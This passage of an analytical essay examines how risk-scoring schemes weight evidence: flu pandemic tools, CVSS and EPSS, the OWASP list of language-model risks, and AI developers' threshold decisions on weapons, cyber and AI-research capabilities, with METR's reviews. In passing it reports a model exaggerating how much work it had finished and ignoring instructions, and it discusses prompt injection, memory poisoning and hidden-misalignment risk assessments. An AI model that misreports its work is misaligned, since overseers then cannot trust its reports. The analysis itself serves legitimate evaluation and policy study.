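None of the viruses that CDC has scored has gone on to cause a pandemic, so there are no pandemics to compare the ranking with. The closest thing to a test involves a similar tool that the World Health Organization (WHO) derived from CDC's. *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2017 experts used only pre-pandemic information to score the North American pig viruses that had supplied six of the eight gene segments of the 2009 pandemic virus. The emergence score was a range, 5.46 to 6.03, because data on immunity were scarce.

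The result is weak support for the tool, though Yamaji and colleagues call the exercise a proof of principle. Five of the ten other assessments gave emergence scores above that range. The highest, 7.03, went to H7N9 bird flu, which has not caused a pandemic. The experts also knew what had happened in 2009, which is more likely to have raised their scores than lowered them. But one case can't refute the ranking, and H7N9 may have been the greater danger until China began mass poultry vaccination in 2017, after which human cases fell sharply.

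In June 2021 WHO's experts gave their lowest scores, 4.53 for emergence and 4.18 for impact, to the group of H5 viruses that the Texas strain belongs to. H5N1 viruses from this group then spread to the Americas and infected American dairy cattle. Emergence means spread among people, which hasn't happened, so the cattle infections don't show that the emergence score was too low. Avian Flu Diary's *ECDC Update & Risk Assessment* (2026) relays a European update of 1 December 2026 that lists five US human cases in October and November, one of them fatal, and no new cases among the patients' close contacts. Events have neither confirmed nor contradicted the moderate rating.

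The two tools rated six of seven viruses similarly. This is evidence that the ratings are repeatable, but little evidence that they are accurate, since both tools rely on the same kind of expert and the same formula for weights. The exception was a group of pig viruses, one of which ranks first on CDC's list, according to Avian Flu Diary's *CDC Adds 2 New H5N1 Viruses to Their IRAT List* (2025). WHO's tool rates the group well below H7N9.

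Laboratory results usually can't test the score because they are inputs to it. In April 2013, however, CDC had to score H7N9 before anyone had finished the animal transmission experiments. Experts inferred a 7 for the missing indicator from the virus's other features, and also ran the calculation with a 1 and a 10. The emergence total was 5.2 with a 1, 6.4 with a 7 and 7.0 with a 10. When the first results arrived in May, experts' average score for that indicator was 7.0, which matched the inferred score, though this was a single guess about one input.

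Burke and Trock rightly call it a misconception that the tool can predict the next pandemic virus. But officials who use its scores to choose vaccines are relying on higher-scoring viruses being more dangerous on average, and no one has shown that they are.

### Software flaws, with and without outcomes

Software security has developed its scoring schemes further, because attacks produce new outcomes every day. The older of its two main schemes, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst records features of the flaw, such as whether an attacker needs special privileges and whether an attack would expose confidential data, and a fixed formula computes the score.

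The weights in that formula came from expert opinion. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, measured how well version 3 of the formula reproduces the opinions of the people who maintain it. The formula's scores differed from the nearest scores that fit those opinions perfectly by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. So the formula does what its designers intended, but NIST didn't test whether they were right about which flaws are dangerous.

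The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the designers of version 4 based its scores on expert comparisons of whole cases. They sorted 15 million possible combinations of features into 270 sets and asked experts to compare examples from the sets. They then calculated an order from the answers and had experts mark where one severity level ends and the next begins. An AI company could similarly ask reviewers which of two sets of test results looks more dangerous. The resulting order would reflect how reviewers actually judge models, which may differ from the weights they would state.

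A fixed formula gives people the same score only if they enter the same features. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) examines why analysts evaluate the same kinds of flaw differently, and finds that most analysts know about CVSS's problems but still consider it useful.

#### Learning from attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) introduced the first version, a regression simple enough to run in a spreadsheet. It used 16 variables to predict attacks in the year after a flaw became public. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which uses 1,477 variables to predict attacks in the next 30 days. The researchers had 6.4 million records of attempted attacks against 12,243 of 192,035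 published flaws, or 6.4%.

Companies need this sort of ranking because the median company repairs about 15% of its open flaws in a month. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines two measures of a good repair list: efficiency, the share of flaws on the list that attackers exploit, and coverage, the share of exploited flaws that are on the list. On a combined measure of the two, where 1 is perfect, the third version of EPSS scored 0.779 and the second 0.429. Jacobs and colleagues calculate that a strategy using the third version takes one-eighth of the effort of a comparable strategy using CVSS.

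Learned weights don't explain all of that eightfold difference. CVSS measures severity, and a severe flaw may never be exploited, so predicting exploitation isn't a fair test of it. EPSS also uses far more information. The CVSS scores that most companies receive depend only on features known when the flaw became public, whereas EPSS takes in new evidence every day, such as published exploit code. The improvement from the second version of EPSS to the third also suggests that better information helps. Both versions use the same learning algorithm, and although the researchers tuned it better for the third, they also had more data on attacks and better indicators.

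EPSS still uses the experts' ratings, since 15 of its variables are individual features from CVSS. It divides the work as Dawes proposed, with experts judging the features and a model combining them, but on a much larger scale.

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS leaves out impact. Security teams often use both scores together, according to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026). AI developers would face a similar gap if they learned weights from reports of misuse. Most reports would concern common and fairly minor harms, and the indicators that predict a scam may not predict a biological attack. The records can also mislead because the sensors behind EPSS mostly recognise attacks by known patterns, so a flaw exploited by a new kind of attack can look safe.

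### The OWASP list of language-model risks

OWASP, a community of security practitioners, publishes a top ten of security risks in applications built on language models. The 2026 edition combines expert opinion with incident data. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, explain the method, which they helped to develop as leaders of the project. About 29 practitioners scored 20 candidate risks for importance. Three language models sorted 6,639 publicly reported incidents, most of them into the same 20 categories, and a statistical model corrected the counts for sorting errors. With both results on a common scale, the combined score is:

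0.75 × expert vote + 0.25 × incident rate

The vote and the incidents agreed only weakly. On Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The largest disagreements were:

| Risk | Rank by vote | Rank by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (text that hijacks a model's instructions) | 1 | 12 |
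| Poisoning of a model's long-term memory | 4 | 16 |
| Attacks through the interfaces that connect models to tools | 7 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 13 | 2 |
| Use of a model as a weapon | 17 | 8 |

Lambros and Wilson offer plausible explanations for each. Memory and tool attacks are too new to have produced many recorded incidents. Misinformation ranks high partly because the data include many deepfakes, which experts may not regard as flaws in a language model. Prompt injection causes fewer public incidents than its reputation suggests because developers defend against it.

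The explanation for prompt injection applies to other hazards too. When safeguards prevent most incidents, a formula fitted to incidents will underrate the danger. If AI companies put strong safeguards on every model that scores high on a biology test and no attacks follow, high scores will look harmless in the data.

Lambros and Wilson give the vote more weight than the incident data because the list is meant to express a consensus of practitioners, and because the data are noisy and miss some risks more than others. They set the data's share high enough to move a risk noticeably when the two sources differ widely, but too low to overturn the consensus. The data can reverse the voters' order of two risks only if the gap between them in the data is more than three times the gap in the vote. Three risks are ranked by the vote alone because the researchers couldn't estimate how many incidents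 of those kinds were missing from the data.

These reasons support giving the vote more weight than the data, but they don't justify a weight of 0.75 over 0.6 or 0.9. A ratio of three to one would be correct if the vote and the data were independent measurements of the same quantity on the same scale, and the data had three times the error variance of the vote. Nobody has measured the error in the vote, and the two may not measure the same quantity, because the practitioners rated importance and the incidents show frequency.

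Lambros and Wilson also describe the expert ranking as robust, because none of the four language models they tried sorted a test set of incidents better than the existing method. Three of the four were the models that had done the original sorting. The test was only about how to count incidents, so it doesn't show whether the 29 voters were right.

The formula only reordered the ten risks from the previous list. The working group made the most consequential choice outside the formula, by excluding six new candidates, including memory poisoning, which the voters had ranked fourth.

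### What untested weights are good for

Because the weights in these schemes are fixed and public, readers can trace any change in a total to a change in particular scores. CDC's experts first scored the H3N2 pig variant in 2011, when there had been 12 human cases. By the time they rescored it, there had been 321, but its emergence score fell from 6.5 to 6.1 and its impact score from 5.4 to 4.5. New blood tests had shown that many adults already had antibodies against it. Anyone who thinks the experts gave the antibodies too much importance can see how much that indicator counted and dispute it.

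Scoring also lets anyone see when officials override the result. In 2014 CDC adapted the tool to compare ten groups of H5N1 viruses for the national vaccine stockpile. One group scored 5.99 and another 5.94, but officials chose a third, which had scored 5.61, because they also had to consider production deadlines, contracts and which vaccine viruses were available. That may have been the right choice.

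Outsiders can also check the arithmetic. Trock and colleagues print the lowest weight as 0.001, so the ten weights add up to 0.991 instead of 1. Their formula gives 0.01, which is the figure in CDC's later report. The error changes a total by less than a tenth of a point, but nobody could have caught a similar error in a committee's unwritten judgment. Low confidence in an indicator can also show where research is needed. A US network of flu laboratories now produces data specifically for the CDC and WHO exercises, according to *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports*.

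None of this makes the scores accurate, and reporting them to two decimal places can make them look more accurate than they are. Trock and colleagues warn that a score "may create a sense of precision that is unfounded". In 2025 CDC gave a newer H5N1 strain an emergence score of 5.59, 0.20 below the Texas strain's 5.79. WHO's tool uses only seven indicators for emergence and ranks immunity second instead of fourth. Applying WHO's weights to CDC's scores for the Texas strain raises its total to about 6.17, a larger change than the difference between the two strains. CDC sensibly treats the strains as similar because their ranges overlap. Lambros and Wilson likewise sort the OWASP risks into three tiers and do not rank the risks within the bottom tier, although the published list numbers them all.

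The invented AI company could borrow CDC's formula for weights, but with only three indicators, the formula gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 to the first, second and third in the ranking. If the reviewers rank red-teaming first and the benchmark last, the model's total is about 53, below the line of 60. If they reverse the order, it is about 72. The reviewers would not have to set the weights themselves, but their ranking would still decide the verdict.

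CDC's treatment of missing data is more useful to the company, which never ran an uplift trial. It could add the trial as a fourth indicator with equal weight and try scores of 0, 50 and 100, which would give totals of about 46, 58 and 71. The reviewers would then know that they were about to decide without a trial result that would put the model over the threshold if it scored above 57.

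## What AI developers' published threshold decisions show about weights

The invented company had a formula, so it could test how much its verdict depended on each number. Real AI developers rarely have a formula, but they publish much of the evidence behind their decisions. With each major release, a developer issues a system card, a report that gives the model's test results and the company's verdict on each capability threshold. The reasons given in system cards roughly show the stated weights, but a company reaches too few verdicts each year for anyone to estimate its captured weights.

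### Novel weapons and Claude Mythos 5.1

In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judges the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is the novice threshold for known weapons. The higher one concerns new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold but judged that it had not crossed the higher one.

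| Indicator | Weapons | Result | Anthropic's mark | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Known | 0.81 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Known | 0.87 | Above 0.80 | Yes |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Known | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average | Yes |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | Known | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 | No |
| RNA sequence test, design | New | Above the mark | 75th percentile of 57 people | Yes |
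| RNA sequence test, prediction | New | Above the 90th percentile | 75th percentile of 57 people | Yes |
| AAV capsid packaging prediction | New | Above the mark | Score of an existing program | Yes |
| Biology experts' rating of the help | Both | Median 2 of 4 | None | – |
| Chemistry experts' rating of the help | Both | 3, 3 and 0 of 4 | None | – |

On the experts' scale, a 3 means help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, which is how two of the three chemistry experts described it. A 4 means rare insights of the kind a world-leading expert might offer.

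The model passed all three of these marks for new weapons. The RNA test also had a higher mark, the best human participant's score, and one of the model's eight attempts beat it on prediction. Anthropic still decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, because of four weaknesses that it calls disqualifying. The model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and gave confident estimates and unworkable plans. Anthropic describes the automated tests for new weapons as early indicators that are "necessary but insufficient". High scores therefore couldn't establish that the model had the capability, although low scores would have been strong evidence that it didn't.

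On this threshold, Anthropic also seems to have let experts' red-team findings decide where they diverged from automated scores. The scores rose modestly from the earlier Mythos 5, but biology experts who had tried both models rated the new one the same or lower. This is the opposite of the overreliance on benchmarks that evaluators are suspected of.

The chemistry experts disagreed widely, but this probably didn't affect the verdict. Their average rating was 2 and their median was 3, both below the threshold of 4. Even if the expert who gave a 0 had agreed with the others, none would have rated the model as equal to a world-leading specialist. The disagreement would have mattered a great deal with a threshold of 2.5, because the average would have fallen below it and the median above it.

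The small size of the panel is a bigger problem. If one qualified expert in five could get help worth a 4 from the model, a panel of three would include no such expert about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a panel of ten would include none about one time in nine. With three chemistry experts, the absence of a 4 is therefore weak evidence that the model can't give that level of help.

The red-teamers also generally used an earlier version of the model, which Anthropic hadn't given the usual training against harmful requests, so that refusals wouldn't hide its abilities. Anthropic suspects that the disqualifying weaknesses were somewhat more severe in this version than in the released model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. The company saw similar weaknesses in the released model, so the problem doesn't overturn the verdict. But the most influential evidence may have been biased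 towards the company's conclusion.

#### An indicator that pointed the other way

One exercise came closer than any benchmark to what the higher threshold describes. Five biologists with doctorates, two of them specialists in plant disease, were each paired with an expert in using language models and given 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

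Anthropic agrees with the organisers that non-specialists largely closed the gap in expertise. That is evidence that the model has crossed a threshold about replacing specialists, yet in its conclusion the company cites the exercise mainly as evidence that the model lacks new ideas. The exercise had five teams and used a harmless substitute task, and its specialists weren't necessarily among the few best in the world. These are good reasons not to give it a large weight, but the expert ratings also came from a small group, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it weighed the exercise against the ratings.

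#### Opposite burdens of proof

Anthropic handled uncertainty differently at the two thresholds. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower one because it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model does. It is also uncertain about the higher one, but concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed it.

This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because the safeguards were no longer tied to the verdict. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic kept the additional restrictions on biology research that it had introduced with Mythos 5, although it placed neither model over the higher threshold. The verdict seems to depend on whether the model probably has the capability, and the safeguards on whether the chance is high enough to justify precautions. Under the rule for cut-offs given earlier, precautions are justified at a much lower probability than the verdict requires. Anthropic also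 notes that it may spend less time deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold if the relevant safeguards are already in place. The choice of weights then matters less, because every plausible set leads to the same action.

The judgment has been close for some time. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it called its verdict on new weapons "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The next update, Mythos 5.2, came in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary by a regular reviewer of these reports, quotes the results of another team exercise. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided the model had not crossed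 the threshold.

Mowshowitz agrees with that verdict but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". The question is fair, because the estimate of time saved had risen by nearly 80% and a reader can't tell whether that closed most of the remaining gap to the threshold or very little of it. Mowshowitz calls these assessments "a function of vibes" but grants that they usually lead to good decisions.

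### Staff experience and the AI research threshold

To clear Mythos 5.1 on its threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic had to reject both of the threshold's conditions: that the model could replace its researchers and engineers, and that progress had sped up dramatically, probably because of automation. It used five kinds of evidence and dropped a sixth:

| Indicator | Result | How Anthropic used it |
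|---|---|---|
| Staff's daily use of the model | Not close to replacing researchers | The most significant factor |
| CoBench, a test on past engineering problems | Slightly below Claude Opus 5 | Further evidence against replacement |
| Capability index, which combines many benchmarks | 161.98, on the recent trend | Evidence against acceleration |
| Internal measures of the pace of research | No sustained doubling due to AI | Evidence against acceleration |
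| Outside testing by METR | Strong on one task, below expert level on two | Consistent with the verdict |
| Older automated research tasks | Not run | Dropped |

This is the clearest statement of relative importance in any of these decisions, though Anthropic ranks the indicators without giving numerical weights. The top-ranked indicator is the impression staff formed by using the model for their own work before release. They concluded that it could not replace them, especially the more senior staff. They saw it state guesses as facts, exaggerate how much it had finished and ignore important instructions. Daily use covers far more of the job than a benchmark does, which is a good reason to weigh it heavily. But Anthropic quotes no specific examples, so outsiders can't judge how serious the failures were.

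Anthropic applied this ranking when it interpreted results from CoBench, a test in which the model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly lower than Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for that kind of work. Anthropic gave more weight to the staff's judgment and suggested that the lower score might be an artifact of the test, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations.

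Staff impressions have been unreliable on a related question. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, they reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain on average, but the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Some gap is expected because faster individual work doesn't translate fully into faster progress, but METR suspects that the staff also overestimated their gain. So Anthropic discounts its staff's estimates of how much the model speeds them up but relies on their judgment of whether it could replace them. This may be right, since people might notice a colleague's failings more accurately than they measure their own speed, but they might also be reluctant to conclude that they are replaceable.

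#### What happened to the saturated tests

Anthropic did not run its older automated research tasks on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. Leaving them out is sound in theory, since a saturated test mostly adds noise.

This did affect the verdict, however. Tests like these are most useful for ruling a capability out. If a model can't do short research tasks, it can't do a researcher's job. But a model that passes may or may not have crossed the threshold, so the verdict has to rest on the remaining evidence, which in this case was mostly impressions and internal measurements. Anthropic thus went from preset tests that could settle the question to an overall assessment that it described in February 2026 as more subjective than it would like.

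METR explains its own weighting more fully than Anthropic does. It had ten working days of access to the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. The model did impressively on a contest to train a small language model quickly, but fell below expert level on an open-ended research task and a test of conceptual argument. METR gave the weak results more weight because it thinks real AI research depends more than most tests do on foresight and on working without constant feedback. It concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, but noted that it had not set out to check whether Anthropic was complying with its threshold.

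METR's reasoning is a claim about how the indicators relate to the criterion, so others can dispute it or look for evidence. If someone measured how AI researchers spend their time and found that most of their work resembled the training contest, METR would have a reason to change its weights.

### GPT-6 Astra and direct demonstrations

OpenAI concluded in under a month that a model had reached Critical, its most serious cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower because it could find flaws and parts of attacks but could not complete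 an attack on a hardened target by itself.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. It had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security, monitored the model's use and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. Two days later, it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

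The published evidence had three main parts. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the answers might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it also found and used two flaws that were not yet publicly known. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

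OpenAI doesn't assign weights to these parts, but concludes that "all together" they show that the model meets the threshold. The expert tests still look decisive, because they come closest to the attacks that the threshold describes, which work on hardened systems and exploit flaws that the model found itself. The benchmark scores alone would have been ambiguous. Astra scored only 42.4% on a different test, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The average of 100% and 42% is 71%, and nothing in OpenAI's policy indicates whether 71% is Critical.

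Cybersecurity evaluators can test directly whether a model can attack a real browser on an isolated machine, while biologists have to infer the danger from substitutes. A direct demonstration makes the weights of the indirect indicators much less important.

Applying the first condition still required some inference. It requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert tests that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. The reviewers may plausibly have had more evidence than they published, or they may have reasoned that a model able to break those two could break others. Treating the condition as met when in doubt is also the cautious choice.

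OpenAI's two announcements used different standards of evidence, as Anthropic's two verdicts did. In August OpenAI acted because it couldn't exclude the capability, and it didn't decide that the model had it until September. It took most of its internal precautions because of the August judgment. If it had waited for the September one, it would have spent another three and a half weeks developing the model under weaker controls.

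### Weighted sums or vetoes

Anthropic's decision on new weapons seems to treat a weakness as a veto that no score on another test can offset, so the rule resembles "all must pass". The definition of the threshold supports this rule, because a substitute for a leading specialist would need ideas and judgment as well as knowledge. OpenAI's decision on Astra is closer to "any one triggers", because the policy lists two conditions that are each sufficient, and a few successful attacks were enough.

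The two companies' definitions partly explain the difference. Anthropic also has a higher tier for cybersecurity, which a model reaches only if it can do all three of the following: run whole operations autonomously, develop new offensive capabilities and persist as defenders adapt. Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier, while noting that the model was getting closer to the higher one and that the company had not yet seen novel offensive capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model has to meet only one of the conditions. Reviewers at the two companies could therefore weigh the same evidence in the same way and reach opposite verdicts.

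The published scores are also consistent with a weighted sum. If Mythos 5.1 gets 90 for its RNA prediction result and 50 for each expert panel's average or median of 2 out of 4, the equally weighted average is 63, so a cutoff of 70 also gives a no. To distinguish a weighted sum from a veto, a researcher would need a model with the same weaknesses but far better scores elsewhere. A veto would still give a no, but the sum would give a yes once the other scores were high enough. Mythos 5.2 moved slightly in that direction from Mythos 5 and the verdict stayed the same, but a weighted sum with a high enough cutoff would also have given that verdict.

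Each added veto raises the chance that reviewers will wrongly clear a dangerous model. Anthropic carried over two disqualifying weaknesses from Mythos 5 and added two more for Mythos 5.1. Suppose that a future model does cross the threshold, and that for each item on the list, reviewers have a 10% chance of mistaking a minor weakness for a disqualifying one. If these mistakes are independent, reviewers would wrongly clear the model 19% of the time with a list of two and 34% of the time with a list of four. They can reduce this risk by demanding stronger evidence for each weakness. They could also check whether a user can get around it, for instance by having an expert supply the ideas. Anthropic did some of this checking and found that better prompts and tools helped with some of the problems, but that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained.

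### Second judgments of the same evidence

If another group reviews a developer's evidence and reaches a different verdict, it may have weighted the evidence differently, interpreted the threshold differently or had access to different information. Anthropic's AI research threshold is the best case for separating these explanations, because METR studied the matter from inside the company.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings from 11 weeks of research between August and October 2026. METR examined internal test results, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how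 the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

The threshold is a doubling, so that range runs from well below it to well above it. Everyone involved could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about whether the threshold was crossed. The choice of analysis, including the weighting, is enough to change the answer when results are this close to the threshold.

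Anthropic and METR also interpret the capability index differently. Anthropic saw a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by progress at roughly the old rate. METR treats the recent period as one of faster progress. A one-time jump and a faster rate are hard to tell apart over a short time. If an index that used to gain one point a month has risen 24 points in a year, its pace may have doubled, or it may have jumped 12 points once and otherwise continued as before. The index also can't separate the latest models from one another. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98 (95% interval 158.20 to 169.00) and Mythos 5 scored 159.46 (95% interval 156.30 to 165.46).

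METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But it disagrees about the company's early warning threshold, because METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed it. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

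#### How much depends on the wording

Cotra (2026) goes further than METR's official review in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thinks the threshold has probably been crossed already. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the project and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra summarizes the policy as setting two conditions for crossing the threshold: Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause.

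In September, however, Anthropic had reported that it did not observe a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This test is stricter than the one Cotra describes because it counts only acceleration the company has observed, not acceleration it expects. It can also be read as requiring AI to account for the whole doubling. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. That would pass the test Cotra describes but fail Anthropic's if it is read this way.

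The disagreement was therefore partly about what the threshold meant, and better weights would not have resolved it. In November, days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic again decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected. Cotra reports that the company had already warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic declared the threshold met before the end of the month because it expected a doubling. The change seems to owe more to the part of the definition about expectations than to any dramatic new test result.

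Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. It also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what to make of it. Publishing all of the evidence would let more people weigh it, but would not make them agree.

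#### The same verdict for different reasons

Evaluators can reach the same verdict while weighing the evidence differently. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions. Its argument consists of claims with likelihoods stated in words. One main claim is that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is "very unlikely". The report describes it as "unlikely" in two of the four supporting claims and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two.

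The conclusion is stronger than any of the claims supporting it, which makes sense only if those claims are at least partly independent. The company gives its claims in words, so suppose, with invented numbers, that "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. Starting from even odds and treating the four lines of evidence as fully independent gives a combined probability of about 2%. If all four rest on the same underlying observations, the probability might be no lower than 20%. The verbal labels don't show which figure is closer to the company's view, and a critic who accepted all four supporting claims could still reject the conclusion.

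Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they gave most of the weight to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal report.

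The two verdicts agree, so a record of the verdicts alone would not show the difference in weights. That difference will matter when the models improve. Someone who relies on limited capabilities has to reconsider with every more capable model, while someone who relies on the safeguards can stay reassured as long as the safeguards keep working.

### Whether the weights move after the results arrive

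Developers have several reasons for not fixing the weights in advance. Anthropic argues that its methods must change as models gain new abilities and new uses. It says automated tests are short and carefully chosen, so they may miss general improvements that make biological research more productive, and may not reflect how people work with models. It plans to retire one test, DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, because it doubts that a good score means a design would work. When Anthropic changed how it runs the Virology Capabilities Test, the score of Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and that of Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. A formula with fixed weights would have included that noise in its total.

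The obvious worry is that a company that can change the weights after seeing the results can reach any verdict it wants. It has a strong commercial reason to prefer that a model has not crossed. Anthropic's September report contains enough changes and reinterpretations to see which way they went:

| Choice | Direction it pushes the verdict |
|---|---|
| Treats the lower CoBench score as a possible artifact | Towards crossed |
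| Does not read lower scores on parts of the AAV test as a loss of ability | Towards crossed |
| Plans to retire a screening test on which the model did badly | Towards crossed |
| Drops research tasks after models beat the human results | Towards not crossed |
| Adds two disqualifying weaknesses for new weapons | Towards not crossed |
| Calls a high score for harmful manipulation inconclusive | Towards not crossed |

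Three of the six choices went against the company's commercial interest, so the company wasn't simply explaining away inconvenient results. But those three mattered less, because they concerned results that would hardly have changed a verdict. The other three removed evidence of danger or added grounds for clearing the model.

The last row is the most direct example. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic had associated with its higher threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are real defects, but the simulated targets were part of the design, so a reviewer could have decided before the test how much a high score against them should count. If a company discounts a score only after seeing that it is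 high, the test can only count as evidence of safety.

Careful experts who learn about a test's faults by using it could make the same choices, so none of this shows that the verdicts were wrong or that anyone acted in bad faith. An outsider can't distinguish the two explanations from the report alone, and the reviewers may not be able to either, because people tend to have a poor sense of how they weigh evidence.

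Anthropic sometimes sets standards that outsiders can hold it to. When it introduced more informative measures for the RNA sequence test, it kept applying its marks to the original measures, so it could not pass or fail a model by switching measures. It also published an estimate that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85% on CoBench. A company that set such marks could still overrule them, but it would have to explain why. The weaknesses that decided the verdict on new weapons have no comparable mark. Reviewers could set one by describing, before they see the next model, what they would accept as a genuinely new idea and how many experts would have to find such an idea.

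## Attempts to put explicit numbers on the link from AI tests to risk

Developers sometimes announce in advance which test score would worry them, as Anthropic did with its 85% mark on CoBench. Outsiders then know what might change the developer's conclusion, but not how much risk that score implies. Some researchers have tried to estimate the risk by asking experts how much a given test result raises the chance of real harm. Others combine many test results into one score, using a formula that sets the weight of each result.

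### Experts who turn test results into probabilities

Cybench is a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. It includes the fastest human team's time on each puzzle, which ranges from a few minutes to a day. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, March 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop in which cybersecurity experts estimated how crime would change if an AI model could solve five of these puzzles.

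The experts considered a criminal group that sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware, and steals data or demands a ransom. They estimated only the probability that the criminals succeed with their malware once the phishing has worked. Professional forecasters had put this at 25% without AI. For each puzzle, the experts assumed that the criminals' AI model could solve that puzzle but no harder one. They had 7.5 minutes to read and give a first estimate, 5 minutes to discuss it in one of two separate groups, and 2.5 minutes to revise it.

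Of the twenty experts invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. Murray and colleagues excluded two of the seven because they had misunderstood the question, so the last three rows of the table use estimates from five people, three in Group A and two in Group B. The two rows above them also include two experts who answered only those questions. The figures are averages of the revised estimates.

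| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | – | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Analyse a malicious script | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| Exploit a memory flaw in a network tool | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| Get around a filter on Python commands | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| Escape from a restricted Python environment | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
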